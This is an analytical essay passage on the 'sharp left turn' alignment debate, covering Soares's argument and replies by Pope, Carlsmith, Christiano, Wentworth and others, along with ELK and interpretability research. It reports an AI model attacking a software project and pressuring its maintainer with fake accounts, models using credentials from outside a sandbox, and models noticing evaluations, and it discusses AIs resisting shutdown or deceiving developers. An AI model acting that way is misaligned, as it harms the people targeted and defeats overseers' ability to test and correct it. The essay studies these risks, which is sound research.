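Ngo's comment also questioned the timing. He granted that accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals, which includes avoiding shutdown, both have a logical structure. But he asked why an AI should learn to pursue goals coherently before it becomes superhuman at science, or at about the same time. He imagined someone before the industrial revolution who reasons that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, and that people will soon control enormous amounts of energy and so will soon create enormous amounts of matter. The premise is true, but creating even a human-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than people can generate. This is a sharper form of Ngo's 2021 disagreement with Yudkowsky. Soares's essay has no argument about the timing, and if superhuman science came long enough before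 the coherent pursuit of goals, researchers would have a superhuman scientist to work with before they faced a dangerous planner.

### Do alignment methods survive progress?

In 2023 Pope also tested the prediction against recent machine learning. He listed eight alignment techniques, including training on human ratings and having a model rewrite its own training texts, and eleven advances in capabilities, such as better rules for choosing a model's size and ways for a model to look things up. He expected no advance to interfere catastrophically with any technique. Some techniques would need adjusting, but he thought ordinary engineering could do that, especially as the people behind the advances hadn't tried to keep the techniques working. His main exception was interpretability research that depends on the details of a network's internal structure. He was also more worried about AIs that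 repeatedly refine their own training data, because models get their values mostly from data. He proposed that researchers pick pairs of techniques and advances at random and measure the interference.

This is a sensible test that anyone can run. Its weakness is that the eleven advances were all modest. If a technique keeps working after each of them, that is some evidence that it will keep working after the next one, but much weaker evidence that it would keep working after a change as large as the one that separated humans from chimps.

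Beren Millidge goes further in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Developers who train a language model on human ratings use a reward model to predict how good each answer is, and the reward model is often only a small addition to the main network. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. An AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it's bad, but no such simple rule helps it act effectively in an uncertain world. He adds that language models have learned a lot about human values from text, because people discuss those values constantly.

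Millidge admits that a system optimizing directly against a reward model may find ways to fool it, and that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent. The second admission matters more, because most of his reasons concern whether an AI can tell what people would approve of. Soares already assumes that it can, but doubts that it will care.

Byrnes thinks the two sides are picturing different amounts of supervision. He is against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one, and an AI with a robust wish to help people could likewise apply it to things that nobody can do yet. The pessimists ask whether the wish would stay robust while the AI kept finding new ideas and options. If people check each discovery, they can give feedback on it before the AI moves on. If the AI generates, tests and accumulates ideas alone for a long time, it is in the position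 of Ev's humans. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects developers to build AIs that work alone in this way, and he warns that the close supervision of 2025 was a poor guide to how people would use them.

### How exact do an AI's motives have to be?

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the argument in their 2025 book, where they claim that training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives and that a superhuman AI with such drives would take over. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote his critique shortly before he joined Anthropic, agrees that the drives may well be strange, and that a system that optimized the whole future for slightly wrong values would leave nothing people care about. But he denies that anyone needs to build such a system. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown, and he thinks this leaves much more room for error.

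One of his examples is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. If honesty would have kept the AI safe, schmonesty will too, as long as the two agree in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which make some errors no human would when recognizing cats but are still reliable enough to use on new photographs. The concept has to be far more exact to create the most cat-like image possible. Carlsmith also points out that AI training differs from evolution, which couldn't have aimed people at genetic fitness directly because nobody had the concept until recently, whereas language models learn what honesty means early in their training.

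He still has two large worries. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to gain power without lying, and an AI may behave well in training to mislead its developers. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives. His optimism is mostly about AIs of intermediate ability, which people can still deny many opportunities to go rogue, and which could help with alignment research. His critique is therefore strongest for the period before the point that Soares describes. It undermines the inference from "the motives are imperfect" to "the result is a catastrophe", but it doesn't remove the problem after that point.

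### What would count as evidence

Soares said in advance that he would not be reassured if AIs learned to answer moral questions as well as other questions. He noted that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimp more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. He expected AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and thought this would create a false sense of security. Besides a technical understanding of intelligence and the thresholds he couldn't name, he said a full superintelligence that had never taken the turn would certainly convince him, though he conceded that this would come too late to be of use.

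Soares has good reason to discount an AI's moral answers, since an AI needs to know what people approve of in order to deceive them. Discounting every improvement in behaviour is harder to justify, though. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence for their view, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence against it. If Soares's view predicts improvement as confidently as Pope's does, improvement doesn't favour either view, but Soares also can't count present failures as confirmation of his.

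Some evidence from 2026 supports Soares's argument that an AI's good moral answers don't guarantee good conduct. In July, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute reported no harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute's researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, though when asked separately it often called such an attack harmful. An AI can therefore judge an action correctly and still take it, which is a problem for anyone who infers good conduct from good judgement, as Millidge comes close to doing. But no leap in ability came before the attack, so the study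 can't show that a leap would cause alignment to fail. The researchers had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so their results don't show how often it would attack in ordinary use.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same study. Anthropic found a similar drop when it tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a program from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's November 2026 report on the release of Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2, the newest model, is also better at finding software bugs. This roughly matches Pope's prediction, because developers reduced a serious fault without starting again, even as abilities rose.

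But the newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK institute, reports that in 96% of cases an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A well-behaved model could notice a test too, so the suspicion doesn't prove that the model behaves well only because of it. But a model that restrains itself only when it suspects a test would get the same score as one that has learned restraint. The lower rates are therefore weaker evidence about unwatched behaviour than they look, and weaker still about an AI that could reliably tell when nobody was able to stop it.

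In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That leaves open whether the models' aims were good or bad. But if capabilities leapt in the way Soares expects, the main reason for thinking the risk low would disappear, and developers would have to rely on the alignment training that METR was unwilling to vouch for.

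## Soares's survey of research plans and the researchers' replies

In his second essay, Soares asked whether each of the many plans alignment researchers were pursuing in 2022 would keep an AI aimed at a goal its developers chose, even after its capabilities had generalized far beyond its training. He says solving this problem would be necessary but not sufficient, and he doesn't think it is the only one worth working on. He praises everyone he criticizes, because he doesn't think a poor attempt at the problem is worse than no attempt.

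### The diamond test

Owen Cotton-Barratt and others had proposed training AIs to be truthful. People could then ask an AGI whether it was plotting against them, and how to fix it if it was. Soares replies that this helps only if truthfulness is more likely than other good traits to survive the sharp left turn, and that nobody has given him a reason to think it is.

He makes the point with a much simpler goal, an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, and such an AI wouldn't need to accept correction. Soares thinks researchers have basically no idea how to build it. They could reward an AI for making diamond-like things in many training environments, but he expects that after the turn it would pursue something else, as humans did when they invented contraception. Truthfulness is harder to specify than diamond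 because it depends on what the operators come to believe, how the AI translates its own concepts into theirs, and what it can honestly leave out.

One commenter expected ordinary training to produce a diamond maximizer, because "diamond" would probably remain a useful concept after an AI's discoveries, as "apple" did after physicists discovered quantum mechanics. Another doubted that the diamond maximizer has to come first. The right way to aim an AI may depend on the target, so a method for teaching human values might work for them but not for diamonds. This is a fair objection to the test, but it still doesn't give a reason to think that truthfulness would last.

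Cotton-Barratt replied that truthful AI was never meant to solve the hard part. He hoped it would give society better institutions for facing problems like alignment, and would attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise work on anything related. He also said he didn't see the hard part clearly enough to attack it directly. A co-author of the truthful AI paper agreed that making an AI truthful runs into much the same difficulties as aligning it. Both largely accepted Soares's verdict, and objected mainly to his treating the proposal as a solution.

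### Getting an AI to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, and Christiano's ARC made it a research programme. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict footage in which everything looks fine, even though it has in some sense worked out that the footage no longer shows what is happening in the bank. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two kinds of reporter that might result from training a system to answer questions about the bank. A "direct translator" reports what the model has worked out, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. The two give the same answers wherever people can check.

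Soares discusses a version of the plan in which developers train the reporter alongside the AI. The reporter flags any thought of deception, and gradient descent then removes it. His first objection is that gradient descent may not have produced the AGI's latest abilities, and so may be unable to correct them quickly. He also expects the AGI to develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. He imagines someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learning to decode what they see. Their tools work up through the primates, then suddenly don't help them understand a human who is thinking about topology. A reporter that did keep up with the AGI would have to be extremely capable itself, and its developers would have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

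One of the ELK researchers replied that this misdescribed the plan. They didn't expect to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, because it might not know. They wanted reliable answers to a narrow set of questions, enough to tell whether an action would have good consequences. The researcher thought that training a powerful AI on the tasks currently available would by default lead it to disempower humanity, even if its capabilities grew smoothly, and that ELK was meant for that problem. Christiano thought the sharp left turn also mattered for ELK, since a reporter might be honest about questions people can answer but fail on the ones they can't.

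### A perfect measure of value

Vivek Hebbar objects that training corrects an AI's aims along with its abilities. This objection is strongest if the developers can judge perfectly how good every outcome is. Even if they can, Soares expects many of the gains in ability to come from sources other than training.

A commenter explained how that could happen. If training resembles evolution, the AI might think, act and learn for the equivalent of a billion seconds between one small adjustment and the next, and the sharp left turn could happen in that time. The commenter expected developers to build AGI differently, with code that plays the role of learning within a lifetime. The AI might then go through millions of small turns, rather than a single sharp one, as it learned about the world. Nearly all would make it more capable, and any could damage its alignment.

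A theorem published four years later gives Soares some support. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true, so rewarding correct answers does encourage honesty. But it also proves that no training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents is certain to produce an honest one, even if the evaluators never make a mistake during training. The theorem doesn't establish how likely failure is, and it doesn't cover training methods that favour honest agents for some other reason.

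### Plans that aim at the problem

Soares is more positive about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and he wants people to put more effort into it. But he thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts in an AGI that had taken the turn, the AGI was built in a way that made it easy to aim, and researchers understood it deeply enough to aim it. He doubts all three, and he thought most researchers in 2022 had set themselves much easier targets.

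Soares gave the most credit to John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds will arrive at the same ones. If so, researchers might be able to find a concept inside an AGI and make the AGI pursue it, even after its way of thinking had changed. Soares praised this as an attempt to solve the actual problem, though he expected it to fail.

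He explained its appeal in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023). Suppose someone wants to predict the velocity of one particle in a box of gas after a long time. Without near-perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and enough computing power to calculate the answer, even a superintelligence can do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends on the particles' average energy. Humans and superintelligences would therefore both need the concept of energy, or something equivalent. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are concepts of the same kind.

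Soares shared this hope but thought Wentworth had oversold his mathematics. One theorem meant to show how such concepts arise worked only for an infinite number of variables, so it didn't cover real-world cases, which are finite. Wentworth admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases, but doubted that this fully explained why his impression differed from Soares's. Soares still thought the direction was promising and wanted to see a repaired theorem.

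Wentworth, commenting on the 2022 essay, described what an ambitious form of interpretability would have to do. Its tools would have to keep working when developers changed how they build AIs and when the concepts an AI uses changed. They would also have to reliably connect structures inside the network to things that people understand. Researchers would need a guarantee that no dangerous thinking bypassed the structures they could read. He added that understanding a hundred parts separately isn't the same as understanding the whole. If it were, researchers would already understand neural networks, because a single artificial neuron is very simple.

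### The tally and the imaginary opponents

Soares counted about three lines of research supported by MIRI that were addressing part of the problem, though too slowly to improve humanity's chances by much. He thought research on natural abstractions might help if it succeeded wildly, and so might sufficiently ambitious interpretability work. He thought current interpretability work could make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved the main problem, and so could Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation, which tries to make an AI's goals adjust correctly when its picture of the world changes.

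Soares counted at least nine approaches that either assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. Truthful AI, ELK and Hebbar's proposal are among them. So are Eric Drexler's plan to divide AI into narrow services, Evan Hubinger's hope of finding and publicizing a training method that makes AIs both capable and aligned, and Andrew Critch's efforts to get AI developers and governments to cooperate. Soares was glad that some people were looking for ways around the problem, but he compared the field to one with many contingency plans and no Plan A. He was pleasantly surprised by the number of promising directions, but most of the field's working hours were going elsewhere. He expected research like MIRI's to need a century at the pace of the previous decade.

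Most of the dialogues are Soares's paraphrases of what people think, and he warned that he had probably got some of them wrong. He showed a few to the people concerned, but stopped because it was delaying publication. Only the exchange with Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman uses real quotations, at their request. One commenter on *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases when the researchers' own texts were available to quote. Another answered that checking every section would have made such a broad survey too much work to write, and that readers could correct it in the comments. Readers did correct it on several points, so the verdicts are best read alongside the replies.

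A commenter defending Drexler accused MIRI of misrepresenting him for years, and argued that dividing AI into modules makes it easier to inspect, just as three people would find it much harder to plot together if they could communicate only through a chat channel that someone else could read. Soares had considered only whether narrow services would be powerful enough to matter, and whether an AGI would end up inside one of them.

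### Christiano's four routes

Christiano wrote the most detailed reply. He explained that ARC's researchers write down specific ways an AI's abilities could reach far beyond its training, such as following longer chains of valid logic or continuing to learn by trial and error once in use. They then ask whether a proposed alignment method would still work in those cases, and add any gap they find to a list of problems. Christiano named four ways an AI could gain abilities other than directly through gradient descent, and argued that none is fatal to this approach.

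An AI might search internally, for example by trying many hypotheses and keeping those that fit the data. Christiano thinks aligning such a search is much like aligning gradient descent. Developers can't reach the inner search directly, so they have to get gradient descent to produce an AI that aligns its own search. Training has to reward this, and an aligned search has to be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. The inner search may also work differently from gradient descent, so ARC tries to avoid methods that depend on the details of either.

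Something like natural selection might also happen inside the AI. Patterns of thought that gain influence would come to dominate its behaviour, even though the AI never predicted they would work well. Christiano finds this trickier, because training has less control over the process. He hopes either to handle it the same way as internal search, or to run deliberate searches powerful enough to find whatever the selection would have found. ARC gave it low priority because it seemed remote from existing systems.

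Christiano replies that if an AI is still aligned when it starts reasoning about how to think better, it will try to improve its thinking in ways that keep it aligned. He argues that if humans had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have steered their culture towards increasing it.

Finally, an AI might invent algorithms that bring new alignment problems, much as people who want to flourish might build AIs whose goal is to make paperclips. Christiano considers this a real danger, but he points out that an aligned AI would also see it and would be working on it. He thinks humans should try to prepare such an AI to succeed, as they would future generations of people. In the meantime, researchers can look for particular algorithms that cause trouble and try to align them.

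His answers about better thinking and new algorithms both assume that alignment has worked up to that point. Soares expects it only to appear to have worked, so these answers don't address his main worry. Christiano's complaint that the sharp left turn is too vague to guide research is harder to dismiss. He made it even though he had been around MIRI for a long time and thought he understood its position better than almost anyone outside it. He wanted to know what computation an AGI could be running that would keep tracking reality while a reporter trained on it stopped doing so. He had looked at many concrete cases, including some where people couldn't understand why the AI's reasoning worked, and found none that showed the approach would fail.

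### Must a problem be concrete?

Wentworth objected that the hard part may be finding a faithful concrete version of a problem, in which case a researcher who works only on already concrete problems will fail. He argued that if similar obstacles keep turning up in different plans, people should take them seriously even before anyone can formalize them. He compared waiting for a formal statement to insisting that nobody has any idea whether an updated vaccine works until a large clinical trial is over. He also thought Christiano's method would systematically miss dangers that nobody had yet imagined.

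Christiano replied that by a "concrete" difficulty he meant one that someone can illustrate with examples and show to defeat particular plans, even if it isn't formalized. He would accept the sharp left turn as a summary of many such failures, but he thought existing plans fail for more basic reasons, so there was no pattern to summarize. He compared himself to a cryptographer who fixes a known way of intercepting messages while a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Wentworth called this a good reply and said he basically accepted it. Another reader pointed out that a cryptographer can close every known hole and still be defeated by a quantum computer, because the system rested on an assumption that nobody had examined. Wentworth's worry about unimagined dangers therefore still stands, though the example doesn't help researchers decide what to work on.

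### Shah and Ngo

Rohin Shah agreed that his plans hardly address the sharp left turn, and said this was because he thought it unlikely. As he understood it, Soares's argument requires that advanced capabilities have roughly one natural structure, which nearly any AGI will end up with. Shah doubted this, and thought that if several structures are possible and the dangerous one is only the default, better oversight might change which one an AI develops. His own plan was to make human overseers as good as possible at spotting problems, both in what an AI does and in how it reasons. He conceded that if Soares were right about the single structure, this wouldn't help much unless it succeeded wildly.

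Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. He could see why Soares was worried but not why he was so confident. He was unsure how far above human level an AI would be before the turn came, which might leave more room than Soares expected. He also expected that some useful ideas would be ones nobody had considered yet, and recognized that Soares might find this frustrating because it made Ngo's position impossible to refute. He still wanted more people to work on the assumption that the problem is hard. A 20% chance would justify a great deal of research, so Ngo and Soares disagree more about how to divide the effort than about whether to make it.

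Soares doesn't appear to have answered Christiano, Shah or Ngo in the discussion under the essay. Bensinger did reply to a reader who wondered whether, on Soares's view, studying today's models was useless. Bensinger thought Soares would say that deep mastery of how these models reason would be valuable, but that most researchers weren't attempting it. He added that people will have little time to study an AI equivalent to a human mind, so understanding it could be harder in practice than understanding today's models, even if it were inherently easier. This explains why Soares wants the work done in advance, but it doesn't give the concrete example Christiano asked for.

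### What became of the plans

ARC has moved on from ELK as Soares knew it. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, says that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments on current models, and that ARC now organizes its work around what it calls the matching sampling principle. Much of this work is on estimating a network's typical output by analysing its internal structure, at least as accurately as by running it on many random inputs. ARC has developed fairly general methods for some of these problems and launched a public contest to improve its estimates for simple networks with random weights. One of its researchers wrote that ARC made faster conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 than at any time since he first interned there in 2022.

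Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, wants to find explanations of how networks produce their behaviour and use them to detect misalignment. This is closer than the old plan to the ambitious interpretability that Soares favoured. But the contest uses random networks, which have learned nothing, so it is a long way from revealing what an AGI believes.

Other researchers have turned ELK into experiments. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides a public benchmark in which one model has knowledge that it doesn't state, and a second model has to guess it. Some of the methods it tests examine the first model's internal activity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a language model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good. It aims to make the model answer, when in use, as it would for an ideal evaluator, better than any it met in training.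 Both make the problem measurable, which Christiano's method calls for. Soares's question still applies to both, since an AI that has learned to extrapolate from weak evaluators to strong ones might stop doing so when its abilities suddenly increase.

Some interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind have adopted more modest goals. Soares had used Neel Nanda as his imaginary advocate of interpretability. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Nanda and colleagues among DeepMind's output. It also lists a report in which the company's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into simpler pieces, after poor results on practical tasks. This shift fits Soares's complaint that the field aims at achievable targets, though good researchers should also give lower priority to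 tools that perform badly.

### From "can't be done" to a moratorium

In 2022 Soares had little hope of a political solution. He thought the chance to get the leading AI developers to cooperate had passed in late 2015, and he said global coordination "can't be done". But he encouraged people to prove him wrong, and suggested they practise by getting the world to prepare for the next pandemic. He also thought coordination would help too little, because officials can't tell real solutions from bad ones and building an unaligned AGI gets cheaper every year.

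Three years later, Soares was arguing for this kind of coordination. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Soares's 2025 book with Yudkowsky was written to argue for "an aggressive global moratorium" on AI research and development. Bouchard objects that such a moratorium makes sense only if AGI is very likely to arrive soon, and thinks Soares and Yudkowsky's confidence about this is open to criticism.

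The change is smaller than it looks, because Soares had already called sufficiently good global coordination a way to win and expected the research he most valued to take far longer than the time available. Someone who believes both has a strong reason to try for a halt, even with poor odds. The politics may also have improved. A later commenter on the 2022 essay thought that events had favoured Critch's strategy over Soares's pessimism, but still didn't expect the strategy to succeed. A worldwide moratorium would address Soares's concern that people outside an alliance of developers could still end the world, but not his other objections. Falling costs would make a halt harder to enforce each year, and officials would still have to judge when alignment was solved well enough to lift it.
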